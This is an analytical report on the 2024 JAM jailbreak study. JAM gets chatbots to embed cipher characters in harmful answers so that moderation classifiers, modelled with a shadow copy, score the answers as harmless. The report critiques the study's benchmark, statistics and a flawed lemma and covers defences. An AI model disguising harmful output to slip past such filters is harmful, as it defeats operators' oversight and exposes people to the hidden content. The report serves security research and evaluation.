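# JAM: A 2024 Study of Jailbreaks Against the Filters on Chatbot Answers

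## What JAM is and which safeguards it was aimed at

JAM, short for Jailbreak Against Moderation, is a method of getting harmful answers out of a chatbot even when its operator runs every answer through a separate filter. Haibo Jin, Andy Zhou, Joe D. Menke and Haohan Wang, all then at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, posted a preprint about it in May 2024 and published the paper later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model (the text-generating AI system inside a chatbot) produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Most earlier jailbreaks targeted only the model, while JAM also targets the filter.

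In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Against Moderation Guardrails via Cipher Characters*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced the JAM attack and JAMBench, a test made up of 160 questions they wrote by hand to set off the filters on chatbot answers. They ran JAM on four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama-3) and reported jailbreak success almost 20 times that of the earlier methods they compared it with. They also proposed two countermeasures.

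### The layers around a hosted chatbot

A company that hosts a chatbot can protect it inside the model, through training, and outside the model, through checks on its inputs and outputs.

Training produces the familiar polite refusal. Human annotators rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the highly rated ones. Developers also construct jailbreaks and train the model to resist them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, counts such safeguards as the first line of defence. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so this defence has gaps, and attackers who find a new kind of input tend to stay ahead.

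The other layer is the moderation guardrail, a separate classifier that checks a model's input or output and blocks what it scores as harmful. A classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, here categories of harm. In *SoK*, a survey of such guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) stress that they don't alter the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training. According to *Safety and content filters*, part of Google's developer documentation for Gemini, the filters block harmful output but don't directly influence the model's behavior. An operator can therefore tighten or replace a guardrail without changing the model.

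Jin and colleagues sort guardrails by whether they check the input, the output, or both. They say the makers of closed-source models had increasingly moved to checking both. Companies still build their defences this way. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which deals mainly with cyberattacks, the company combines trained refusals with system-level classifiers and offline detection of abuse.

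### One request, three outcomes

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a letter threatening a neighbour with violence, and the operator has guardrails on both the model's input and its output.

1. The input guardrail scores the request. If the score is too high, the model never receives the request and the user gets an error message.
2. If the request passes, it reaches the model. Normally the model declines, in its own words, and the user gets a refusal.
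3. If the model complies, perhaps because the user has wrapped the request in a jailbreak, it writes the letter. The output guardrail then scores the letter. A high score means that the user gets a filtered-out error in place of the letter; a low score means that the user gets the letter.

The request can end in a refusal, a filtered-out error or a harmful answer. A refusal and an error may look much the same to the user, since neither contains the requested letter. The difference matters for safety research because when the output guardrail produces the error, the model's training has already failed and the harmful text exists on the operator's servers. Wang and colleagues include this distinction in their definition of a successful attack, which requires the model to produce harmful content and the guardrail to let the exchange pass.

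Providers handle blocked content differently. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked request to an OpenAI model hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud returns an error, while a blocked answer usually comes back empty with a marker that the content filter stopped it. If the application displays answers as the model writes them, the user may already have the opening when the filter blocks the rest. If the filtering system is down or too slow, the answer goes out unfiltered. When a Gemini filter blocks an answer, it deletes the text and sends no feedback to the model.

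### How a score becomes a block

A guardrail outputs numerical scores for the text it checks. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Each score is the classifier's confidence that the text belongs in that category. Google computes two scores per category, one for how probable the harm is and one for how severe it would be. This report uses "harm score" for all of these, with a higher score meaning that the classifier rates the text as more harmful.

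To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to set a threshold for each category. The simplest rule is to block a text if its score in any category is at or above that category's threshold.

In an invented example, the operator sets every threshold at 0.50, and the threatening letter scores 0.82 for violence, 0.34 for harassment and 0.02 for self-harm. The guardrail blocks the letter because one score above the threshold is enough. It also blocks a fight scene requested by a novelist, which scores 0.56 for violence. This is a false positive, a harmless text that a filter blocks. Raising the violence threshold to 0.60 would let the fight scene through, but it would also let through any genuine threat that scored 0.58. No threshold removes both kinds of error unless the classifier scores every harmful text higher than every harmless one.

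Real classifiers fall short of that even when nobody is trying to fool them. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that in tests, the company's current moderation model scored 0.95 for sexual content but only 0.64 for threatening harassment, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Building such a classifier also takes a lot of work. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues describe how OpenAI defined the categories, instructed the people who label examples, controlled the quality of the data, and searched production traffic for rare kinds of harmful text.

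Providers also differ in how much they leave to the customer. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic verdicts, and warns that a proper refusal can trigger a flag because it discusses harmful content. Google lets customers choose a threshold for each category, and these adjustable filters have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash. Customers cannot adjust its filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data. "The filter on Gemini" can therefore refer to different configurations, depending on who set it up and when.

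### What earlier tests of jailbreaks left out

Jin and colleagues started by noticing that an existing jailbreak prompt that got a commercial chatbot to answer a question about explosives sometimes produced only a filtered-out error when they put it in front of a question about self-harm. The jailbreak had worked on the model in both cases, but the output guardrail caught the self-harm answer.

The JAM study found that standard test sets of harmful questions contained few that led to answers the output guardrail would block. That makes a reported success rate hard to interpret. If a test had 100 questions and only three led to such answers, a jailbreak that always fooled the model but never the guardrail would still score 97%. A reader could easily conclude from that figure that the chatbot's defences as a whole had collapsed, even though only three questions had tested the guardrail.

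Jin and colleagues created JAMBench to address this problem. Its questions cover four categories (hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm) at medium and high severity. Jin and colleagues attribute these categories to OpenAI's guardrail, but they match Microsoft's categories for its Azure filter more closely than OpenAI's own longer list.

### The idea behind JAM

An attacker who wants the threatening letter has to get the request past any input guardrail, get the model to write the letter, and then get the letter past the output guardrail. JAM handles the first two steps with a jailbreak prefix, text placed before the harmful question, which it takes from an existing method. A good prefix alone leads to the filtered-out error, because the output guardrail still blocks the letter.

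The new part is the cipher characters, which JAM has the model mix into its answer so that the guardrail scores it as less harmful. In the invented example, the plain letter scored 0.82 for violence against a threshold of 0.50. If the version with cipher characters scores 0.31, the guardrail lets it through. The threat is just as severe, and someone who ignores the extra characters can still read it.

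Choosing characters that lower the score is difficult from outside because providers do not publish the inner workings of their guardrails. Jin and colleagues therefore used a shadow model, a local imitation of a guardrail that the attacker cannot inspect. They fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further) until its scores resembled those of OpenAI's moderation classifier, and used it to guide their choice of characters. The approach depends on the copy being close enough to the original that a disguise that works on the copy also works on the original. The attack was also tailored to an earlier classifier, since OpenAI's present moderation model dates from 26 September 2024, four months after the preprint.

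The attack exploits a difference between classifiers and human readers. A classifier learns from examples which patterns of text go with which labels, and it scores a new text by its form. A threat with foreign material scattered through it resembles other threats less, so its score can drop even though the meaning is intact. A human reader who knows the question and sees that part of the text is padding can still work out the message.

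In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a similar weakness in its own defences. Attackers had got its models to disguise their answers with riddles or by substituting innocent words for dangerous ones, and the answers looked harmless to a classifier that examined nothing else. These attacks changed the wording rather than inserting characters, so they don't test JAM itself, but they support the general point that an output filter can fail on a text whose meaning is clear to the person who asked for it.

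The disguise has to be heavy enough that the guardrail doesn't detect the harm, but light enough that the answer can still be read. The model also has to produce a competent answer while following odd instructions about how to write it. An answer can therefore get through the filter without delivering anything harmful, so a fair test of JAM has to check both whether answers get through and whether they are harmful.

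Jailbreaks had used ciphers before 2024, but mostly on the request. The user encoded the harmful question, in Morse code for instance, so that it would not trigger the model's refusal training. JAM leaves the request in ordinary language and disguises the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists enciphered requests among older techniques, most of which many leading models now resist. That resistance comes from improvements in the models' own training, so it does not show whether a classifier checking the answers would recognise a disguised one.

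## How JAMBench was built and what it measures

JAMBench has four categories, each with two severity levels. Jin and colleagues wrote 20 questions for each of the eight combinations, working from a written description of each. Under hate and fairness, for example, medium severity covers insults, mockery and dehumanising language about a group, while high severity covers calls for violence against the group and recruitment to extremist causes.

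Jin and colleagues define the set as malicious questions "whose responses will be filtered out by the moderation guardrail". JAMBench therefore excludes questions about fraud or malware, however harmful the answers would be, unless they also fall under one of the four categories. It also has no harmless questions, so it cannot be used to measure how many false positives a filter produces.

### The comparison with older question sets

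Jin and colleagues compared JAMBench with three older question sets. In-the-Wild has 30 questions on each of 13 types of prohibited content. HarmBench tests attacks and defences together, and JailbreakBench is an open benchmark of how well models resist jailbreaks. Jin and colleagues left out AdvBench because it overlaps with the others and does not sort its questions into distinct categories.

They first ran the questions alone, without any model's answers, through OpenAI's moderation service. The service flagged 12 of the 390 questions from In-the-Wild (about 3%), 27 from HarmBench, 21 from JailbreakBench and all 160 from JAMBench. Each cell of the table gives the number of flagged questions, with their average harm score in brackets.

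| Category and severity | In-the-Wild | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | JAMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and fairness, medium | 0 | 0 | 3 (0.167) | 20 (0.534) |
| Hate and fairness, high | 3 (0.556) | 4 (0.621) | 1 (0.469) | 20 (0.872) |
| Sexual, medium | 1 (0.637) | 0 | 0 | 20 (0.529) |
| Sexual, high | 0 | 4 (0.581) | 10 (0.812) | 20 (0.760) |
| Violence, medium | 0 | 6 (0.751) | 0 | 20 (0.763) |
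| Violence, high | 5 (0.735) | 5 (0.878) | 2 (0.853) | 20 (0.814) |
| Self-harm, medium | 0 | 2 (0.323) | 0 | 20 (0.627) |
| Self-harm, high | 3 (0.830) | 6 (0.968) | 5 (0.705) | 20 (0.873) |
| All flagged questions | 12 | 27 | 21 | 160 |

They then sent the questions to GPT-3.5 and recorded the filtered-out rate, the share of attempts that the moderation guardrail blocked. JAMBench's questions consistently triggered the guardrail at both severity levels and across the categories, while only a few questions from the older sets did.

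JAMBench covers the filter far better than the older sets do. The three older sets together have only one flagged question for medium-severity sexual content, so a result there could only be 0% or 100%. JAMBench has 20 questions for each combination of category and severity, so each question changes the result for that combination by five percentage points.

Part of the gap probably comes from what OpenAI's service was built to detect, so the gap doesn't show that the older questions are mild. At the time, the service had 11 categories, and none covered advice on committing crimes in general. OpenAI has since added categories, including one for instructions on illicit acts and another for illicit acts that involve violence or getting a weapon. The older scope would help explain why, in the observation that started the study, an answer about explosives got past the filter and an answer about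 self-harm did not. The same comparison could well give different counts today, and OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model.

### What a flag says about a question

JAMBench has higher average harm scores than all the older sets in only four of the eight cells, although Jin and colleagues describe its scores as higher. Its averages range from 0.529 to 0.873. On high-severity self-harm, for instance, HarmBench's six flagged questions average 0.968, against 0.873 for JAMBench's 20. Weighting each cell by its number of questions gives an overall average of about 0.72 for JAMBench, 0.75 for HarmBench, 0.71 for In-the-Wild and 0.68 for JailbreakBench. These averages leave out questions the service did not flag. JAMBench has many more questions that set off the filter, but a typical one doesn't score higher than a flagged question from HarmBench.

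A higher score reflects only the classifier's confidence, so it would not prove that a question is more dangerous. The cells are also broad. The description of medium-severity violence, for example, covers both neutral historical references to genocide and requests for instructions on hurting somebody.

JAMBench also doesn't resemble what people ordinarily type into a chatbot. A quarter of its questions are about self-harm, but when Markov and colleagues sampled prompts from OpenAI's users, they found self-harm in 0.04% of them and threatening hate in 0.017%. They also found that real prompts were usually much longer than the texts in public datasets, whereas the example JAMBench questions in Jin and colleagues' appendix are single sentences. These differences matter little for a stress test, but they mean that a success rate on JAMBench is not an estimate of how much harmful material gets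 through in everyday use.

A more serious limitation is how the questions were selected. A question had to set off OpenAI's classifier to be included, so JAMBench cannot show which harmful questions that filter misses when nobody is attacking it. The selection also skews comparisons with other filters. Suppose a second filter is equally good overall but flags different questions. It might flag only 120 of the 160 in JAMBench, and an attacker would then need no disguise for the other 40. The attack would seem to work better against the second filter, but only because Jin and colleagues used the first one to choose the questions.

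For their 2025 evaluation of guardrails, Wang and colleagues took prompts from six datasets, which included JailbreakBench but not JAMBench.

### The severity labels

OpenAI's classifier has broad categories, such as hate, and narrower ones, such as hate that includes threats, but no medium or high level. To train their shadow model, the local imitation of the guardrail, Jin and colleagues had to fit OpenAI's 11 categories into their own eight cells. An appendix gives the conversion.

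| JAMBench category | OpenAI categories treated as high | OpenAI categories treated as medium |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and fairness | Hate | Threatening hate |
| Sexual | Sexual content | Sexual content involving minors; harassment; threatening harassment |
| Violence | Violence | Graphic violence |
| Self-harm | Self-harm | Self-harm intent; self-harm instructions |

In every row, the broad category counts as high and the narrower ones as medium. This reverses OpenAI's ranking. Markov and colleagues name sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and extremely graphic violence as the three most severe subcategories in their scheme, but the conversion puts all three under medium.

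Jin and colleagues put harassment under sexual content and do not explain why. OpenAI makes it a category of its own, and Microsoft lists it under hate and fairness.

The conversion also conflicts with Jin and colleagues' own descriptions of the cells, which class threats of violence against a group and sexual abuse of children as high severity. The questions may be unaffected, since the researchers say they wrote them from those descriptions. But the shadow model learned to treat a training text as medium-severity sexual content when OpenAI's service gave that text its highest score for harassment. This may not have weakened the attack, which only needed to lower the scores, whatever the category was called.

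JAMBench's severity levels are hard to interpret. In all four categories, the high-severity questions have a higher average score than the medium-severity ones, but this may not show that the labels work. Computing those averages required converting OpenAI's 11 flags into eight cells, and Jin and colleagues don't say how they did it. If they used the conversion in the appendix, the high cells contain scores for broad categories and the medium cells contain scores for narrow ones. A classifier could easily give a text a higher score for being hateful than for being both hateful and threatening. The gap between medium and high would then be weak evidence of a difference in severity, and differences between the two levels in JAM's results may not be an effect of more serious content.

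### Which filter the study tested

Jin and colleagues present JAMBench as a test of OpenAI's moderation guardrails. Several details suggest that, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the filter Microsoft puts around OpenAI's models on Azure did the blocking.

The first clue is that JAMBench's categories match Microsoft's, including the unusual name "hate and fairness". Microsoft's filter also grades the severity of each text as safe, low, medium or high, and its definitions of medium and high match JAMBench's descriptions almost word for word. JAMBench's questions are at exactly the two levels that Azure blocks by default. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, the default setting blocks medium and high severity in both prompts and answers and lets low severity through.

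The paper has more direct traces of Azure. Its appendix of links includes one labelled only "Microsoft". A user's post on Microsoft's community forum quotes the error message that Azure returns when it blocks a prompt, and that message contains the same link, with the same identifying number. In their acknowledgements, Jin and colleagues thank a Microsoft research program for Azure credits that paid for part of the project's computing.

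OpenAI's moderation service is also unlikely to have caused the filtered-out errors, because it only returns scores. According to OpenAI's current guide, a model still generates its answers normally when the service scores them. If the service worked the same way in 2024, some other component must have blocked the text.

Some evidence suggests that Jin and colleagues did not reach the GPT models through Azure. They write "GPT-3.5" with a dot, as OpenAI does, while the sample code in Microsoft's *Content filtering* uses Azure's spelling, without the dot. The Azure credits could have paid for rented processors rather than access to the chatbots. Jin and colleagues name the website through which they reached Llama-3 but no host for the GPT models.

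The shadow model was clearly trained on scores from OpenAI's moderation service. The averages in the comparison with older question sets must also come from that service, because Azure reports severity levels, not decimal scores.

The study most likely involved two different filters, one that the shadow model imitated and another that blocked the GPT models' answers, though Jin and colleagues do not say so. If this is right, the two were not interchangeable. Two weeks before the JAM preprint appeared, a developer posting as Jimstacy2 (2024), in *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, asked on Microsoft's support forum how to convert OpenAI's scores into Azure's levels. A Microsoft employee answered that the two companies' services use different systems and that no direct conversion exists. As a rough guide, the employee suggested treating scores from 0.3 to 0.7 as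 medium and anything higher as high, and advised testing this before relying on it. By that guide, seven of JAMBench's eight averages fall in the band that matches their label, and the exception is medium-severity violence, at 0.763.

With two filters, the attack results would mean something different. Jin and colleagues would have designed their disguise against a copy of OpenAI's classifier and then found that it also worked on Microsoft's, which it was not built for. That would be more impressive in one respect, but it would tell us less about how well OpenAI's own classifier resists the attack.

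Azure's error messages can also make blocked questions look like blocked answers. Microsoft's documentation shows that when Azure blocks a prompt, it returns an error beginning "The response was filtered", even though the model has not written a response. When Azure blocks an answer, it normally returns an empty reply and no error. Confusing the two is a real risk with JAMBench, because OpenAI's classifier flagged all 160 unmodified questions, and Azure by default checks prompts as strictly as answers. Jin and colleagues attribute the errors to the output guardrail. They report a single filtered-out rate, which does not show how often the filter stopped a question before the model had answered it.

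## What the experiments on four models found

Jin and colleagues ran JAM on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta that they reached through the website HuggingChat. They compared JAM with five earlier attacks: GCG, ICA, PAIR, CipherChat and GUARD. GUARD is a role-play jailbreak by some of the same researchers, and it also supplies JAM's prefix. It is the most informative comparison because JAM is roughly GUARD with cipher characters added.

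For each attack, the researchers report the filtered-out rate and the jailbreak success rate, which is the share of attempts they counted as successful jailbreaks. They ran the experiments five times and report the averages. The table gives each attack's success rate on JAMBench, averaged over the eight combinations of category and severity.

| Model | GCG | ICA | PAIR | CipherChat | GUARD | JAM |
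|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.1% | 0% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4 | 3.4% | 0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 14.1% | 76.1% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 15.3% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3 | 1.6% | 0% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 7.9% | 66.8% |

JAM did best in every cell for all four models. Its lowest success rate was 52%, for high-severity sexual content on Gemini, while no other attack exceeded 23% in any cell. Gemini's filter was unusually strict on that content, blocking 31% of JAM's attempts and between 62% and 93% of the other attacks' attempts.

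### The headline figure

The figure of 19.88 times in the abstract comes from dividing 75.17% by 3.78%. The first number is JAM's average over GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini. Jin and colleagues call the second "the baseline average", but it leaves out GUARD, the strongest of the five baselines. Neither average includes Llama 3.

The claimed ratio leaves out Llama 3 and GUARD. Including Llama 3 would raise it to about 22. Including GUARD instead, on the same three models, brings the baselines' average to 6.1% and lowers the ratio to about 12. JAM did about five times as well as GUARD alone, which averaged 15.3%. This last comparison is the fairest because it comes closest to measuring what the cipher characters add.

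ICA also lowers the baseline average. It had no successes on either GPT model, and the filter blocked 100% of its attempts on JAMBench. The filter also blocked 95.4% of its attempts on the In-the-Wild questions, although OpenAI's moderation service had flagged only 3% of those questions. The ICA prompt contained three JAMBench questions with harmful answers, so an input filter almost certainly stopped it before the model wrote anything, and its failures probably have little to do with output filters. The three baselines other than ICA and GUARD average 4.9%.

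The filtering comparison has the same gap. Jin and colleagues report a filtered-out rate of 10.21% for JAM, against a baseline average of 54.76%. GUARD alone had a rate of 36.4%, so JAM's reduction is still large, but closer to a factor of four than to the factor of six in the abstract. They also write that JAM had the lowest filtered-out rate across the models, which is true of the averages but not of every individual result. For high-severity sexual content on GPT-4, the filter blocked 5% of CipherChat's attempts and 7% of JAM's.

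### Results on the older question sets

Jin and colleagues also ran all six attacks on the three older question sets. Each cell below gives JAM's success rate followed by GUARD's.

| Question set | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 72.6% / 56.7% | 77.2% / 70.3% | 63.3% / 49.2% | 72.6% / 51.5% |
| HarmBench | 77.3% / 75.3% | 78.5% / 63.0% | 73.5% / 56.5% | 73.8% / 50.8% |
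| JailbreakBench | 72.0% / 71.0% | 76.0% / 67.0% | 77.0% / 69.0% | 59.0% / 32.0% |
| JAMBench | 78.8% / 16.5% | 76.1% / 14.1% | 70.6% / 15.3% | 66.8% / 7.9% |

JAM's success rate is similar on all four sets, while GUARD's falls sharply on JAMBench. This supports the complaint that started the study. Anyone who had tested GUARD on GPT-3.5 only with HarmBench would have reported a success rate of 75%, without knowing that it would fall below 20% on JAMBench, whose questions were chosen to set off the filter.

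On the older sets, JAM's lead is sometimes small. On GPT-3.5 it was two percentage points on HarmBench and one on JailbreakBench. A small lead would be expected if the cipher characters help only against the filter, because the filter blocked just 4.8% of GUARD's attempts on GPT-3.5 with HarmBench, so evading it could add few successes. But on the other models, the lead is often too large for this explanation. On GPT-4 with HarmBench, the filter blocked 8% of GUARD's attempts, yet JAM succeeded 15.5 percentage points more often.

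### What each part contributed

To measure the effects of the prefix and the characters separately, Jin and colleagues ran JAM on GPT-3.5 without the prefix, and it succeeded in 24% of attempts on JAMBench. The prefix without the characters, which is GUARD, succeeded in 16.5%, and the two together succeeded in 78.8%. The combined rate is well above the sum of the two, which makes sense for a chatbot with two layers of defence, since an attack has to get past both. Replacing GUARD's prefix with a well-known older jailbreak lowered JAM's success rate to 44%.

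The filtered-out rates in this test are harder to explain. With characters but no prefix, the filter blocked 44.5% of attempts, about as many as with GUARD alone and five times as many as with the full attack. If the characters hide an answer from the output filter, they should do so with or without a prefix in the prompt. The filter may have blocked many of the questions before they reached the model, a stage where the characters give little protection and a prefix may help. Or the model may have often ignored the instruction to disguise its answer.

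The choice of characters mattered too. In a test on GPT-3.5 that Jin and colleagues added to the published version, characters picked at random averaged about 40%. Repeating a single symbol averaged 12%, less than using no characters at all. So almost any varied mix of characters produces some of the effect, and choosing them with the shadow model roughly doubles it.

The shadow model did not need to be a close copy. Characters chosen with the original toxicity classifier, before any fine-tuning on OpenAI's scores, reached 65%, and fine-tuning added about 13 points. Jin and colleagues conclude from this improvement that OpenAI's moderation model probably has the same structure as theirs. This inference is weak because a copy can learn to give similar scores without sharing the original's design.

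Two other types of classifier did worse as shadow models, averaging 48% and 3%. With the second, the filter blocked 65% of attempts, compared with 43% when there were no characters. Badly chosen characters can apparently make an attack easier to catch, but the 3% average is so far below the 40% for random characters that it is worth checking.

### The Llama 3 puzzle

For Llama 3, the filtered-out column contains only dashes. Jin and colleagues do not explain them, but presumably HuggingChat returned no filtering errors. If no filter was at work, a disguise meant to get past one should have made no difference. Yet success on JAMBench rose from 7.9% with GUARD to 66.8% with JAM, a larger increase than on Gemini. The researchers suggest that JAM works across models because their guardrails respond to the same things, especially a text's length and how recognisable its harm is, but this cannot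 explain the result for a model with no guardrail.

The other three models show the same pattern less strongly. The next table divides the attempts on JAMBench into successes, blocked attempts and the remainder, which are presumably refusals and other failed answers. Some rows add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| Model and attack | Success | Filtered out | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
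| GPT-3.5, GUARD | 16.5% | 42.6% | 40.9% |
| GPT-3.5, JAM | 78.8% | 8.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4, GUARD | 14.1% | 43.4% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4, JAM | 76.1% | 11.0% | 12.9% |
| Gemini, GUARD | 15.3% | 23.3% | 61.5% |
| Gemini, JAM | 70.6% | 11.1% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3, GUARD | 7.9% | none recorded | 92.1% |
| Llama 3, JAM | 66.8% | none recorded | 33.3% |

Evading the filter cannot fully explain how much the characters raised GUARD's success rate on any of the four models. On Gemini, the filter blocked only 23% of GUARD's attempts, so getting blocked answers past it could have added at most 23 points, less than half of the actual gain of 55. On the two GPT models, it could have added at most about 43 points, but the gain was 62.

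The most likely missing explanation is that the characters also weaken the model's own refusals. A model that has to follow elaborate instructions about how to write its answer may be less likely to decline. The test without a prefix also suggests this. On GPT-3.5, 31% of those attempts ended in neither a success nor a block, compared with 41% with GUARD's prefix alone. If this is right, JAM is partly an ordinary jailbreak of the model, and better filters would address only part of the problem.

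Less interesting explanations are also possible. JAM's search may have produced a better prefix than GUARD did as a baseline, or the scoring may have favored disguised answers. Running JAM's exact prompts on Llama 3 without the formatting instructions would help separate these possibilities, but Jin and colleagues report such tests only for GPT-3.5.

GUARD succeeded against Llama 3 in 32% to 52% of attempts with the older question sets, but in only 7.9% with JAMBench. Llama 3 had no filter, so the model itself must have refused the JAMBench questions more often, unless the scoring differed. A low success rate on JAMBench therefore reflects the model's refusals as well as filtering, although JAMBench was meant to test the filter.

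### Precision and the missing judge

Each cell of the JAMBench results is based on 20 questions. If an attack succeeds on 15 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 53% to 89%. Most differences between JAM's cells are well within that margin. On GPT-3.5, for example, JAM's success rates range from 71% to 84% across categories, which is no reason to think that one category is easier to attack than another.

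Running each experiment five times doesn't solve this, because the repeats use the same questions. They show how much a model's answers vary between runs but add little information about how the attack would do on new questions. Jin and colleagues report no intervals. On the conference's checklist, they answered yes to a question about error bars or other measures of statistical significance, explaining that they had repeated the experiments and reported the average.

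The main comparison holds despite this problem. If the 160 questions are treated as one sample, the interval for the success rate on GPT-3.5 is about 72% to 84% for JAM and about 12% to 23% for GUARD. Chance in the choice of questions does not explain a gap that wide, but it could easily explain the one-point gap on JailbreakBench or the difference between JAM's results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

A bigger worry is how successes were judged. Jin and colleagues define the success rate as successful jailbreaks divided by attempts, but they don't name a judge in the definition or in the appendices with further results. It could have been a person, another language model or a search for phrases typical of refusals. PAIR uses GPT-3.5 as a judge, but as part of the attack. The choice matters particularly for JAM because a crude search for refusal phrases could miss a refusal with characters scattered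 through it.

Other jailbreak studies share this uncertainty. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which attack works better rest on apples-to-oranges comparisons or on measurements of low validity. The first criticism could also be made of the JAM study, since an attack with more tries per question has an advantage unrelated to its design. GCG, ICA and CipherChat used the same prompt on every model, while PAIR and JAM generated theirs iteratively. Jin and colleagues give a limit on PAIR's tries in their description of the set-up, but none for JAM's search for a prefix.

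The best evidence that JAM's successes contained harmful text comes from a test in which Jin and colleagues ran the successful answers from GPT-3.5 and Gemini through the moderation guardrail with and without the cipher characters. With the characters, every average harm score was below 0.09. Without them, the averages ranged from 0.58 to 0.92 on GPT-3.5 and from 0.39 to 0.91 on Gemini. This is direct evidence that the disguise works, since the two versions differ only in those characters. It also makes it unlikely that many of the counted successes on these two models were disguised refusals. Jin and colleagues report no such scores for GPT-4 or Llama 3, the models with the most puzzling results.

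A high score does not show that an answer was useful to an attacker. This matters a great deal for instructions, because a moderation classifier doesn't check whether they are correct or complete, and a model writing in an awkward format might well produce instructions that sound dangerous but would not work. It may not matter much for hate speech, where the text itself does the harm.

The same check raises doubts about how the study counted the baselines' successes. The answers counted as successes for GCG and PAIR had average harm scores of no more than 0.055. Either the classifier missed the harm in these answers, or some of them were harmless and should not have counted. If some were harmless, the baselines' true success rates would be even lower than reported, and JAM's lead would be larger.

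### The lemma about a shared optimum

Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why one prompt can defeat both the model and the guardrail. The attacker wants to minimise two functions of the prompt, the attack loss L, which is low when the model is likely to give the harmful answer, and the shadow model's harm score G. The gradient of a function is the direction in which it rises fastest. According to Lemma 3.1, if the gradients of L and G are at right angles throughout the set of allowed prompts, some prompt in that set minimises both.

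The lemma is false as stated. A counterexample is L = x² and G = y², restricted to the line x + y = 1. The gradients (2x, 0) and (0, 2y) have dot product 0 at every point, so they meet the lemma's condition. But on the line, L is smallest only at (0, 1) and G only at (1, 0), so no point minimises both.

The proof claims that the attacker can optimise the two functions independently because their gradients are orthogonal. In the example, that would work if x and y could vary freely, since the point (0, 0) minimises both functions, but x and y must stay on a line where lowering x raises y. Prompts have similar constraints. A prompt has limited room, and an instruction that makes the answer harder for a filter to recognise may also make it harder for the model to write.

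None of the measured results depend on the lemma. The attack needs only a prompt that does well enough on both counts, and Jin and colleagues say that in practice they only had to bring the harm score below a threshold. The experiments test directly whether such prompts exist. Without the lemma, however, there is no theoretical reason to expect that the attack will always find one, for instance against a stricter guardrail.

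### What can still be rerun

Most of the systems that produced these results are no longer available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, the company shut down the study's version of GPT-3.5 on 13 September 2024, before the conference. On 27 October 2025, it shut down its text-moderation models, the family in use when the preprint appeared.

The list gives two shutdown dates for the GPT-4 version, GPT-4-1106-preview, with 26 March 2026 in one entry and 23 October 2026 in another. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user pointed out the contradiction and wrote that the model had already become unavailable in March. The October date has also passed. Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI switched off older versions of GPT-4 on that date, and a newer version of the list no longer includes the model among upcoming shutdowns.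 But OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access to a model after its shutdown date.

Jin and colleagues do not specify a version of Gemini in their account of the set-up, so nobody can be sure of testing the same one. Llama 3 is the only one of the four models that researchers can run on their own machines, because Meta released the model itself, although HuggingChat's settings may have differed. Its result also most needs explaining, and a rerun with a named judge would show whether the jump from 8% to 67% is real.

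## How well defences work against disguised answers

Jin and colleagues tested four defences against JAM. Two were existing methods that add instructions to the prompt, and two were filters they designed to check the answer. The table gives JAM's average success rate on JAMBench with each defence and, in brackets, the fall in percentage points from its rate with no defence.

| Model | Self-Reminder | Goal Prioritization | Either new filter |
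|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.1% (3.6) | 70.9% (7.9) | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 62.5% (13.6) | 51.6% (24.5) | 0% |
| Gemini | 65.4% (5.3) | 53.3% (17.4) | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 61.1% (5.6) | 54.8% (12.0) | 0% |

Self-Reminder is an instruction to the model to answer responsibly, and Goal Prioritization is an instruction to put safety ahead of helpfulness. The researchers placed each in the system prompt, the operator's instructions that come before the user's text. On GPT-4, Self-Reminder cut JAM's success rate from 76% to 62.5%, and Goal Prioritization cut it to 52%. Neither had much effect on GPT-3.5.

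Jin and colleagues blame conflicting instructions. The model gets the reminder from the operator and the jailbreak from the user, and it mostly follows the user. If that is right, such reminders should work better on models that give the operator's instructions more weight, which may be why they helped GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5. But the attack still worked on GPT-4 about half the time.

### Blocking improbable text

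The first new filter blocks answers that don't read like normal text. A language model gives each word of the answer a probability, and the filter combines these into one number, the perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(wᵢ))

N is the number of words and P(wᵢ) is the probability of the i-th word. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. Jin and colleagues blocked any answer with a perplexity above 500.

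Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the word probabilities in an answer. Suppose that mean is 1/50 for an ordinary answer. The perplexity is then 50, and the answer passes the filter. If the mean falls to 1/1000, the perplexity rises to 1000, and the filter blocks the answer. Inserted characters can easily cause such a jump. If half the items in an answer are ordinary words with a probability of 1/50 and half are insertions with a probability of 1/20,000, the geometric mean is exactly 1/1000.

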